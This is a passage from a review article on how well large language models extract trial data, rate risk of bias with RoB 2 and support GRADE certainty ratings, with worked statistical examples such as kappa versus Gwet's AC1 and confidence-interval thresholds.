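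General instructions to think seem to matter less than telling the model what to find. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, compared prompts on 36 studies behind five questions in a Japanese sepsis guideline, using three models from 2024. They extended a plain prompt with either an instruction to reason step by step or a request to find and fix problems in the first answer. Neither made much difference, except that self-review raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on outcomes from 27.8% to 63.0%, still well below the 80.7% that Claude 3 Sonnet reached with the plain prompt.

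The three models were 82% to 92% accurate for background information, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 28% to 81% accurate for outcomes. The gap is partly due to the grading, because a background answer passed if about 80% of it was right, while an outcome number had to be exact. Background items are not always easier, though. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), Claude extracted 1,873 items from ten trials and got 94.8% right overall, but only 78.0% of the baseline characteristics. Its main errors were in numbers of participants.

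Li, Mathrani and Susnjak propose sorting the work into three tiers by difficulty and by the harm an error would do:

- basic study information, which models can extract now with light checks;
- quality assessment, where a model can find passages and draft answers but a person must review them;
- statistical results, where a person must confirm every primary effect estimate.

This is a sensible way to divide a reviewer's time, but the first tier may be less safe than it looks because it includes population characteristics, which a GRADE assessor needs to judge indirectness. If a model records that a trial enrolled "adults" but omits that all of them lived independently, the pooled estimate doesn't change, but the panel may apply it to nursing-home residents with too much confidence.

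### The right digits in the wrong cell

Outcome data are hard to extract because an article usually contains many correct numbers for the same outcome. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a result by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis. A trial with three groups, four time points and two ways of counting patients can have 24 values for one outcome, and a meta-analysis may need only two of them. When Xie and colleagues traced the output of three automated systems, they found that mismatches between the extracted value and the intended result changed the statistical inputs and carried through into the final report.

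In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) asked two models to extract single properties, such as sample size, and then records that tied several properties together. Performance was moderate on single properties but close to zero on complete records linking the variables, the statistical method and the effect size. The models swapped predictors and outcomes, attached numbers to neighbouring analyses, or merged several results from a dense passage into one. They performed worse when given several articles at once. The corpus consisted of studies of statistical associations from five scientific fields, so the near-zero result shouldn't be assumed to hold for clinical trials, though the same types of error occur there too.

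Tables with subgroups can cause extraction errors. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, a July 2026 paper on a system with built-in human checks, includes a test on the IPSOS cancer trial. The reviewers needed the trial's results separately for patients with different levels of a tumour marker. A model that read the article in one pass got at least one value wrong in 8 of the 12 rows and left out 2 more. The same model recovered every row when the system first split the article into separate pieces of text, tables and figures. This is a single table, chosen by the developers, but the result suggests that the model could read the digits and had trouble keeping the rows apart. In the knee-surgery studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro similarly assigned surgical details to the wrong operation, confusing the first repair with the second.

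*meta-pipe* reports that its system's known failures include extracting data from the wrong table and confusing two ways of analysing a trial. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment as planned. Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to a drug, 80 of them take it as planned, and 12 people have a heart attack, including 6 of the 80. The intention-to-treat risk is 12% and the per-protocol risk is 7.5%. A model that takes the events from one analysis and the group size from the other gets 6% or 15%, neither of which is a result of the trial. A reviewer who only checks that each extracted number appears in the article will miss this error.

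Continuous outcomes carry a similar risk. To pool them, reviewers usually need each group's mean, standard deviation and size. The standard deviation describes how much individual patients differ, and the standard error describes how precisely the trial estimated their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so it is much smaller, but articles often print either one after a "±" sign.

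A hypothetical meta-analysis pools five trials of a blood-pressure drug, each with 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. Four trials find that the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo, and the fifth finds 1 mmHg. Each trial's weight is the inverse of the squared standard error of its difference, which is 15²/100 + 15²/100 = 4.5 for all five, so they should have equal weight. But the fifth trial's article gives standard errors of 1.5, and the model enters them as standard deviations. The squared standard error of the difference drops to 0.045, and the trial's weight rises a hundredfold.

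| Data and method | Fifth trial's share of the weight | Pooled reduction, mmHg (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fixed-effect | 20% | 5.0 (3.1 to 6.9) |
| Misread, fixed-effect | 96% | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| Correct, random-effects | 20% | 5.0 (3.0 to 7.0) |
| Misread, random-effects | 27% | 4.7 (1.5 to 7.9) |

A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect, while a random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between trials. This makes the trials' weights more even, which limits how much the misread data distorts the result. Suppose the panel regards 3 mmHg as the smallest reduction worth having. With the correct data, the drug clears that threshold. With the misread data, the fixed-effect result falls clearly short of it, and the random-effects interval is wide enough for a GRADE assessor to lower the certainty for imprecision.

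A plausibility check can easily catch this error, because a standard deviation of 1.5 mmHg would mean that nearly all the patients had almost the same blood pressure. Xie and colleagues leave calculations and such formal checks to ordinary programs and use the language model only to interpret the article. If their system cannot identify a single matching result, it records the ambiguity and does not combine numbers from different time points.

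### Errors that survive an update

Even a very accurate extractor will leave errors in many studies. Suppose a model gets 98% of items right, a review needs 20 items per study, and errors occur independently. All 20 items would be right in about 67% of studies (0.98²⁰), so about one study in three would contain at least one error. In a review of ten studies, the chance of a completely correct table would be under 2%. At an accuracy of 93% or 94%, which otto-SR and the agreed answers in Khan and colleagues' test reached, only about a quarter of studies would be free of errors. Real errors, however, cluster in difficult articles. In the knee-surgery review, both models got 90% of the fields right in one study and 60% in another. At the same average accuracy, clustering would leave more studies entirely correct but put more errors in the others.

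These errors accumulate because a living review keeps its old rows. In the hypothetical above, a table of 10 studies contains 4 wrong values on average, and a table of 30 contains 12. New trials will gradually dilute most of these errors, but they would do little to offset the misread standard errors. In a fixed-effect analysis, it would take 100 correctly entered trials of the same size to match the weight of the one trial with misread standard errors.

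Updates also bring new reports of old trials. The prostate-cancer review had 22 publications for its 10 trials. Each follow-up report can contain a later death count for the same patients, and someone has to decide whether it replaces the earlier one. If a model treats the follow-up as a separate trial, the meta-analysis counts the same patients twice. Xie and colleagues' system therefore gathers all reports of a study into one packet before extracting anything. The system tested on IPSOS sends a value to a person if the cut-off date is unclear or the first and later reports differ, even when the model's confidence is high.

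The extractor can also change between updates. Kataoka and colleagues warn that OpenAI may update GPT-4o without notice, which could change their results. Their own test gives some idea of how large such a change could be: moving from GPT-4o to o3 with the same prompts raised accuracy on numbers by about 14 points. Even if the new model is more accurate, the table then combines rows from two models that extract data differently. If the old model tended to take a trial's last time point and the new one takes the main time point, the recent trials may seem to show a different effect, and the panel could mistakenly look for a clinical explanation.

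A model's answers can vary without any known change of version. Oami and colleagues ran every extraction three times with the same prompts, and the outcome answers were consistent only 45% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. They used the public web interfaces, where they could not control the version or settings, so they could not tell whether the variation was random or came from an unannounced update.

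Version records would help with part of this. For each value, a team can store the exact model version, prompt, settings, date and page of the article. Kataoka and colleagues used dated versions of both models, and Ahuja and colleagues' system logs which version of its extraction rules each run used. If a team discovers a fault in one version, it can use these records to find all the rows that version filled in, although they don't make a value correct. A model that runs on the team's own computers stays the same until the team replaces it.

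Before each update of the review, the team re-tests the current model on a fixed set of trials whose data people have already checked, to see whether its answers have changed. The set should be fairly large and include difficult outcomes and items that the articles do not report. A test of 100 items will show about two errors at 98% accuracy and about four at 96%, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing the answers one by one with those from the last run is more informative, because this shows every change, even if the total score stays the same. The answer key also needs checking. Ahuja and colleagues found that 0.8% of their reference values contradicted the page cited for them. If a team uses its own old table as the key, it will mark correct answers wrong wherever the table contains a mistake.

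To find mistakes already in the table, the team has to extract data from the old trials again and compare the results with the stored values. The computing is cheap. Khan and colleagues paid about $5.50 per publication in 2024, including cross-critique, and Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $3.22 for two models to extract data from all eight of their studies. The main expense is the human time spent on disagreements. If disagreements occurred at the 15.6% rate flagged by Ahuja and colleagues' system, reviewers of a living review with 30 trials and 20 items per trial would have to look up about 94 values at each update. Those values would not include anything that both the old and the new model had missed.

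## Risk-of-bias ratings: why tests of the same task disagree

Reviewers can look up an extracted number in the article, but not a risk-of-bias rating, which is a judgement. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a paper by otto-SR's developers, reports near-perfect agreement on these ratings, with a Gwet's AC2 of 0.98 for randomized trials. In most other tests, language models gave the same overall rating as the published review for a third to 60% of trials.

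### How RoB 2 works

RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for randomized trials. It came out in 2019 to replace an older version, RoB 1, which many reviews still use. As *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes it, reviewers rate a particular outcome of a trial, not the whole trial, in five domains:

- the randomization process, including whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get;
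- deviations from the intended treatment;
- missing outcome data;
- measurement of the outcome;
- selection of the reported result, for instance from several analyses of the same data.

Each of the five domains has a set of signalling questions, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew which treatment each participant had received. Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and an algorithm turns the answers into a domain rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The trial's overall rating is never better than its worst domain rating.

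The algorithm leaves much to judgement, because someone still has to answer its questions. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared Cochrane's ratings with those of three reviewers of their own. In one case, the article did not mention whether the trial had concealed its treatment assignments. Cochrane's reviewers accepted that it had, reasoning that the experienced trial team had probably cut the detail to save words, while Huang and colleagues' reviewers went only by the text. The two groups also differed over trials in which patients knew their treatment and reported their own symptoms to an assessor who didn't know it. Some Cochrane reviewers treated the outcome as safe from bias because the assessor was blinded, while the other group held that the patients' knowledge could still affect it.

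The work is also slow. Huang and colleagues' reviewers needed 31.5 minutes per trial on average, and the model they tested needed 1.9.

### What the tests found

In most tests, researchers choose trials that a published review has already rated, give a model the trial reports and instructions based on the tool's guidance, and count how often the model's ratings match the review's. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. The researchers left the name "RoB 2" out of their prompt so that Claude 2 would work through the instructions instead of recalling a published review from its training data. Agreement beyond chance was slight to fair, with a kappa of 0.22 for the overall rating and 0.10 to 0.31 for the domains.

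Two tests of ChatGPT-4o, run a month apart, gave different results. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave the model only the methods section of each article, and all 75 of their trials had RoB 1 ratings. Of the 53 trials that people had rated high risk, the model rated 28 high and 12 low. Methods sections rarely report how many patients dropped out, so the model may have lacked the evidence behind some of the high ratings. Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, used RoB 2 and found a kappa of 0.51, more than twice the kappa in the first test. But 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, and another review could have given a very different result.

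Huang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials, half about the effect of being assigned to a treatment and half about the effect of following it. The model's overall rating matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, report higher figures for o3-mini-high, but they merged "some concerns" with "high risk", which leaves fewer ways to disagree. They also found that in 55 of the 74 domain ratings where o3-mini-high and Cochrane differed, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently.

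Three other teams used RoB 2. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues customized ChatGPT for trials of public-health programmes (*Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, 2025). Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, 2026). Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues compared o3 with three competitors (*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, 2026).

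| Test | Published | Model and date of test | Trials | Same overall rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | March 2025 | Claude 2, February 2024 | 100 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Di Pumpo and colleagues | June 2025 | ChatGPT-4, February 2024 | 36 | 47% | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues | June 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to August 2024 | 40 | 57.5% and 70% | – |
| Taneri | August 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, January 2025 | 84 | 59% | 0.51 |
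| Rose and colleagues | September 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, February 2025 | 75 (RoB 1) | 51% | 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | March 2026 | o3 and three others, March to May 2025 | 100 | – | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | July 2026 | o3, April to May 2025 | 50 | 36% | 0.14 |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | September 2026 | o3-mini-high, up to February 2025 | 29 | 79% and 86% (two categories) | – |

A paper's publication date is a poor guide to the age of the model it tested. Lai, Lin and Liu's paper came out 19 months after their last test, and Dhrangadhariya (2026) evaluated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Every model in the table dates from spring 2025 or earlier, so these tests cannot establish how well today's best models would do.

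Some of the models' scores were also lower than a program would get by always giving the same answer. Cochrane had rated all 20 of Huang and colleagues' trials on following a treatment as high risk overall, so always answering "high" would have scored 100%, compared with the model's 70%. On the other 20 trials, always answering "some concerns" would have scored 60%, slightly more than the model. In Lai, Lin and Liu's test, the model matched 73% of the domain ratings in one run and 76% in the other, while always answering "low" would have matched 79%.

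### Kappa and Gwet's AC

Researchers use chance-corrected statistics to deal with this problem. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 have the same form:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of trials on which two raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They differ in how they estimate chance. For kappa,

Pₑ = Σ pₖqₖ,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of trials that the first and second rater put in category k. For AC1,

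Pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1),

where πₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ, and K is the number of categories.

Suppose two raters judge 100 trials as low or high risk, and agree that 90 are low. The first rater calls five of the remaining ten high, and the second calls the other five high. Each has rated 95 trials low and 5 high, and their raw agreement is 90%.

| Statistic | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
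|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 | (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 | (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.89 |

If they had instead agreed on 45 low-risk and 45 high-risk trials and split the other ten in the same way, kappa and Gwet's statistic would both be 0.80. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) prefer Gwet's statistic because kappa depends heavily on how common each category is.

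Kappa does reflect a real problem here, though. The two raters never both rate the same trial high-risk, and finding high-risk trials is the main reason for doing the ratings. AC1 can hide this failure completely. A program that rated all 100 trials low-risk would have an AC1 of 0.95 against either rater and a kappa of 0.

Nyrhi and colleagues' test of four models had a similar result. It measured agreement with kappa and AC2, a version of AC1 that can give partial credit when two ratings are close. Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest AC2 (0.45) and kappa (0.13) on RoB 2, but its reported rates imply that it found only 1 of the 20 high-risk trials. o3 found 11, with about 18 false alarms, yet had the lowest score on both statistics. A review team using either statistic to choose a model would have picked Gemini Flash 2.0, so the full cross-table of ratings is more useful than any single coefficient.

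### How well people agree with one another

Human reviewers often disagree about risk of bias too. Minozzi and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.16 between experienced reviewers' overall RoB 2 ratings, as cited in Sahu's (2026) letter about the Claude 2 test, *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*. Taneri cites values from 0.19 to 0.63 across Cochrane reviews. Written rules help. Vidor and colleagues describe a team whose agreement rose from −0.15 to 0.42 after it adopted a document on how to apply the tool. Agreement also depends on the type of question. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* reports that kappa with the older tool ranged from 0.13 for selective reporting to 0.74 for how a trial generated its random sequence, which an article often states outright.

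Gandhi and colleagues compared human reviewers with the model o3 on the same 50 trials. Three reviewers rated the trials without seeing the published ratings, and agreed with one another on 70% of the overall ratings before settling their differences. Their consensus matched the published rating for 54% of trials and o3's rating for 46%, a difference of only four trials.

A published rating is therefore one team's judgement, and treating it as the truth limits the score any model can reach. If published ratings were right for 80% of trials, a perfect model would score 80%. A model that was also right 80% of the time would score about 66%, assuming its errors were unrelated to the reviewers' and were split evenly between the two wrong categories. Some published ratings are also slips. Lai, Lin and Liu found an apparent typing error in Cochrane's ratings of one trial that affected three of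 its five domains.

Random human error cannot explain all the disagreement, because it should not favour one direction. o3 rated 34% of the trials in Gandhi and colleagues' study as high risk, while their panel rated 22% that way and the review authors 12%. o3 rated seven trials high risk that the review authors had rated low risk, and none the other way round. The older GPT models in the tests by Rose and by Di Pumpo were more lenient than people.

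### What could explain otto-SR's 0.98

Newer models probably explain little of the gap. Lai, Lin and Liu tested o3-mini-high, which otto-SR uses for data extraction, and the larger o3 did no better than Claude 2. When Eisele-Metzger and colleagues repeated their test with Claude 3 Opus, the results hardly changed. However, otto-SR's developers added risk-of-bias ratings after their first version and may have used a later model for them.

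Better prompts can help, particularly if they leave less for the model to decide. Huang and colleagues took Claude's answers to the signalling questions and applied the RoB 2 algorithm themselves. In the trials on following a treatment, the share of correct overall ratings rose from 70% to 90%, so the model had often combined good answers into a wrong rating. In the other trials, the share rose by at most five percentage points.

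A prompt that works well in one study may not work well with another tool or set of trials. Taneri, Gandhi and Nyrhi all adapted their prompts from the one in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), an early test on 30 trials with a modified RoB 1. Taneri reports that the two models in that test were 84.5% and 89.5% accurate. With their adapted prompts, the three later teams found kappas from 0.06 to 0.51.

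Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out the studies on which people disagree, since these tend to be the hardest. Wang, Murad and Rajjo did this in a 2026 test of Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 non-randomized studies. They used ROBINS-I, a counterpart of RoB 2 for studies that did not assign treatments at random. It also requires reviewers to judge confounding, meaning differences between the groups that could themselves have affected the outcome. The team kept only studies to which two human teams had given the same domain ratings, and counted a model's rating only if the model gave it twice. Even with these restrictions, Gemini had the best overall agreement at 40%, and GPT reached 23%. Claude's ratings were highly consistent with each other but matched the human ratings poorly.

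The abstract reports an AC1 of 0.67 for the same 40% raw agreement. This is impossible under the formula above, because a chance-corrected score can't be higher than raw agreement. The team presumably gave partial credit for near misses, as AC2 does.

The same limit shows that the choice of statistic cannot explain otto-SR's AC2 of 0.98. Under a common weighting that gives 75% credit to a rating one category off, an AC2 of 0.98 still requires identical ratings in at least 92% of cases. But the 0.98 may refer to domain ratings, which agree more often than overall ratings because a dispute in one domain can change the overall result. In Gandhi and colleagues' test, AC2 across the model, the panel and the review authors was 0.64 to 0.79 for the domains and only 0.30 overall.

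The reference standard seems the most likely source of much of the remaining gap. Replacing published ratings with those of a dedicated panel raised the model's average domain score from 65% to 74% in Huang and colleagues' test, and its overall agreement from 36% to 46% in Gandhi and colleagues'. The effect could be larger still if otto-SR's adjudicators looked only at ratings where the model and the published review disagreed. If a model matches the published rating in 75 of 100 cases and the adjudicators side with it in 20 of the other 25, its score rises to 95%, although nobody has re-examined the first 75.

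Adjudication does not always produce such scores. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 161 items from scratch with RoB 1 and resolve their 12 disagreements. A small model the team trained for the task matched about 73% of the final ratings, compared with 68% for answering "low" every time.

Running several systems on the same independently rated trials would be a much better test. *ROBoto2* (2025) could provide the data, with 521 RoB 2 assessments from a review of paediatric trials. But experts made some of these with a language model's help, which may have biased their ratings towards the model's answers.

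### From a wrong rating to the wrong certainty

In Huang and colleagues' test, Claude sometimes misread how many patients were randomized or how many finished the trial. It then answered the first question about missing data incorrectly, and the mistake carried over into later questions in that domain. One wrong domain rating can be enough to change a trial's overall rating. This doesn't change the pooled effect, but a GRADE assessor may lower the certainty rating if much of the evidence appears to come from high-risk trials.

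The harm from a wrong rating depends on the trial's weight. In the earlier example of five small trials and one large one, the large trial had 64% of the weight and each small trial about 7%. If the large trial has a serious flaw and the model rates it low risk, the certainty may stay high when it should be moderate, and the panel may make a stronger recommendation than the evidence supports. Gemini Flash 2.0's misses in Nyrhi and colleagues' test were of this kind.

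o3's false alarms would do the opposite. If the large trial is sound but the model rates it high risk, the certainty falls for no good reason. A team that excludes high-risk trials from its main analysis would lose the large trial altogether, just as if the screener had missed it. A wrong rating for one of the small trials would probably change nothing.

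## GRADErater and other tools that rate certainty of evidence

Unlike a risk-of-bias rating, which describes one trial, a GRADE rating combines judgements in five domains about all the evidence on an outcome. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which experienced reviewers took a median of 30 minutes per outcome. Several teams have tried to automate this work. GRADErater (GRADE Rating Automation Through Enhanced Reasoning) has the most official backing of these tools. The GRADE Working Group, which created the GRADE method, is developing it for release under the group's own name.

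### The rules behind GRADErater

Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, set out seven principles for the tool:

- compliance with current GRADE guidance;
- transparency;
- human oversight;
- the use of decision rules;
- ease of use;
- understandability;
- continuous improvement.

The team wrote decision rules for each domain from official GRADE sources, and GRADE experts validated them. The rules cover ordinary meta-analyses, which compare two treatments, and network meta-analyses, which compare several at once and can estimate the difference between two treatments that no trial has compared directly.

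Despite the paper's title, the first version runs on these rules, and generative AI features are planned for later. This order seems right, because a rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs and a reviewer can see which input lowered the rating, while language models guarantee neither. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, several of whom also work on GRADErater, trained a version of GPT-3.5 to answer a standard checklist on the quality of systematic reviews. It was 96.5% accurate on average, but when they ran it 60 times on the same reviews, its answers to 9 of the 27 items sometimes changed.

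Asking a model for the rating directly can give much worse results. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gave 22 downloadable models single-sentence clinical claims and asked them to rate the strength of the evidence for each on a four-level scale. Their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical readout of the models' internal activations did better, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims and did not carry over to other topics. The test was hard because a sentence doesn't contain the trials behind it. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, with grades based on an automated risk-of-bias score instead of a GRADE assessment. A model given the full evidence table might do far better.

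The developers are now evaluating GRADErater's rules and user interface. They will then revise the tool, have it appraised, present it to the Working Group and seek formal approval. They later plan to add other languages and connect it to GRADEpro, the software in which many review teams record their ratings. Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop*, a flyer announcing the prototype, also mentions GRADEbot, an assistant for people learning to use GRADE. As of early December 2026, no comparison of GRADErater's ratings with those of experts appears to have been published, so the argument for using it is based on its design.

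### What a rule can compute and what people must supply

Software can easily calculate how much of a meta-analysis's weight comes from trials at high risk of bias. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use that number. It belongs to a seven-part BMJ series on Core GRADE, a simplified version of GRADE for comparing one treatment with another. If high-risk trials dominate, reviewers usually lower the certainty. If the low-risk trials provide substantial evidence, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk trials. When the results are similar, they keep all the trials and don't lower the certainty. When the results differ by an important amount, they use only the low-risk trials.

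A programmer could write this as a few lines of code, but someone must first decide how much evidence is "substantial", how large a difference is "important" and when a trial counts as high risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that rated a trial as high risk if a single item was flawed, another that required two flawed items out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They would accept a threshold of one or two flawed items and question anything higher, but they acknowledge that there is no definitive threshold. A tool can apply whichever threshold the team chooses, and its rating may change with that choice.

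For inconsistency, the usual statistic is I², which estimates the share of the variation between trials that reflects real differences and not chance. With k trials,

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q,

where Q adds up each trial's squared distance from the pooled result, multiplied by the trial's weight. If the formula gives a negative number, I² is zero. A rule that lowers the certainty whenever I² exceeds 50% is simple, but it can give odd results because I² depends on the size of the trials.

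Suppose five trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 mmHg more than placebo, with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. With 100 people per group, Q is 2.2 and I² is zero. With 1,000 people per group and the same five results, Q is 22.2 and I² is 82%. The rule would lower the certainty only for the larger trials, even though they are more precise. If the smallest worthwhile reduction is 3 mmHg, all five estimates exceed it and the disagreement between them hardly matters to a panel, but if it is 6 mmHg, two estimates fall below it and the disagreement matters a great deal. A better rule would also check whether the trials' confidence intervals overlap and whether their estimates fall on the same side of this threshold, which people would have to supply.

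Indirectness is harder to compute because it depends on the panel's own question, which lies outside the trials. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody treatments for covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that the antibodies reduced deaths, and WHO recommended them. The omicron variants then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to, and laboratory tests showed a much weaker effect. The trial reports had not changed, but the panel now treated them as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. A program that rated only the trial data would not have changed its rating.

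Flagging every mismatch would not work either. Guyatt and colleagues advise that differences in age or other illnesses usually don't justify a lower rating, because relative effects seldom vary much between such groups. Surrogate outcomes, such as laboratory values, are a more serious concern. Language models could help by listing the differences between the trials' patients and the guideline's, with the relevant passages, and leaving people to judge which would change the effect.

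A University of Porto project plans a more formal solution, on the grounds that the other four domains have standard methods and indirectness has none. After raters had tried it on 400 to 600 trials, its INDIRECT tool would score individual trials, with cut-offs for serious and very serious indirectness. The tool could make judgements more consistent, but it would have to take the guideline's question into account, because a trial in 50-year-olds may be direct evidence for one guideline and indirect evidence for another.

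For publication bias, software can test for funnel-plot asymmetry, a pattern in which small trials report larger effects than big ones. However, this pattern can have other causes, and the test is weak when there are few trials. *Core GRADE 4* also advises suspicion when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, but someone has to judge what counts as small. In the semaglutide review, the manufacturer was involved in nearly all of the trials, yet even without the two large long-term trials, the others averaged over 600 participants each. People also have to tell the tool who paid for each trial, how thorough the search was and whether any registered trials never reported results.

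### One result, four ratings

Of the GRADE domains, imprecision depends most visibly on a value judgement, although it looks the most mechanical because rating it involves comparing a confidence interval with a number.

Suppose a treatment has a relative risk of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.97), and 100 of every 1,000 patients have the event without treatment. The absolute reduction is the baseline risk multiplied by one minus the relative risk, which is 20 events per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 3 to 38).

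Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, tell reviewers to begin by choosing a threshold. It can be zero, if they only want to know whether there is any effect, or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. If the estimate is beyond the threshold, reviewers rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it falls short, they rate their certainty that the effect is unimportant. In both cases they lower the certainty if the interval crosses the threshold. With no concerns in the other four domains, the example gives these ratings:

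| Smallest reduction that matters (per 1,000) | Conclusion being rated | Interval crosses the threshold? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | There is a benefit | No | High |
| 10 | The benefit is important | Yes | Moderate |
| 25 | There is little or no benefit | Yes | Moderate |
| 40 | There is little or no benefit | No | High |

Every row uses the same trials. A panel that considers any reduction worthwhile would have high certainty of a benefit, while one that requires 40 fewer events per 1,000 would have high certainty that the benefit is too small to matter, and both would be right. A threshold of 40 per 1,000 would be far too high if the event is death, but it might be reasonable for a mild rash and a burdensome treatment. The choice of threshold depends on values that cannot be calculated from the trial data. *Core GRADE 2* holds that these should be the values of patients, or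 of the public where the public is the target population.

The same thing happens with real reviews. Guyatt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 to 6 fewer. The certainty falls by one level if the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, but not if it is 5. In another review, of lower steroid doses for inflamed blood vessels, the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 36 more. With a threshold of 10, they would lower the certainty by two levels because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

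The rating also depends on baseline risk. With a threshold of 10 fewer events, the example above gives moderate certainty of an important benefit. If the baseline risk is 400 per 1,000, the same relative risk means 80 fewer events, with an interval from 152 to 12 fewer. The interval no longer crosses the threshold, so the certainty is high. If the baseline risk is 40 per 1,000, the estimate is only 8 fewer events, so the reviewers would have moderate certainty of little or no benefit. A tool therefore needs information about which patients the recommendation is for and where the estimate of their risk comes from.

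Sample size enters the rating separately. Early trials sometimes report dramatic effects that later ones do not confirm. If the interval does not cross the threshold but the effect is implausibly large (a relative reduction of more than 40%, or perhaps 30%), *Core GRADE 2* tells reviewers to compare the total number of participants with the optimal information size. This is the number that a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. For a binary outcome, a standard formula for the size of each group is

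n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the risk without treatment, p₂ is the risk with it, and 7.85 corresponds to the usual error rates of 5% and 20%. With a baseline risk of 10%, a trial would need about 6,400 people in total to detect a 20% relative reduction, but only about 4,000 to detect a 25% reduction. *Core GRADE 2* mentions both as typical choices. A meta-analysis of 5,000 people would pass with one and fail with the other.

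Some software hides these choices. *GRADE analysis*, the documentation of a web application, sets the boundaries for small, moderate and large effects at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. A team that accepts these values has made a judgement about what matters to patients, perhaps without noticing. The application also rates imprecision as serious if any study has 400 or fewer participants. Taken literally, this rule would lower the certainty when a sound trial of 300 people was added to ten large ones, even though the extra trial made the pooled result more precise.

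### Earlier tools

Attempts to automate GRADE go back more than a decade. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, tested SAQAT, in which reviewers answer a checklist and a statistical model converts the answers into the probability of each rating. Two people using the tool independently agreed well on the overall rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, which gives partial credit for near misses. But when a reviewer new to GRADE used the tool on 15 other meta-analyses, agreement with an experienced GRADE assessor was only 0.11. It rose to 0.35 after the team adjusted the model, but this figure is probably too high because they tested the adjusted model on the same 15 meta-analyses.

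A tool can therefore make its users agree with each other but not with an expert. The way the tool scored answers also produced some of the agreement between users. They rarely agreed on whether the trials' patients and treatments applied to the question, but these answers had little effect on the indirectness rating, which depended mostly on whether the trials used surrogate outcomes.

SAQAT was usually stricter than the expert, partly because it added up small flaws across domains, whereas the expert ignored any flaw too small to justify lowering a domain's rating. The expert followed normal practice, but SAQAT's approach has some merit. *Core GRADE unpacked* (Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new emphasis on treating each domain and the overall certainty as continuous. If two domains are both borderline, a panel might reasonably lower the certainty by one level in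 total. A program that makes a separate yes-or-no decision in each domain could lower it by two levels or not at all.

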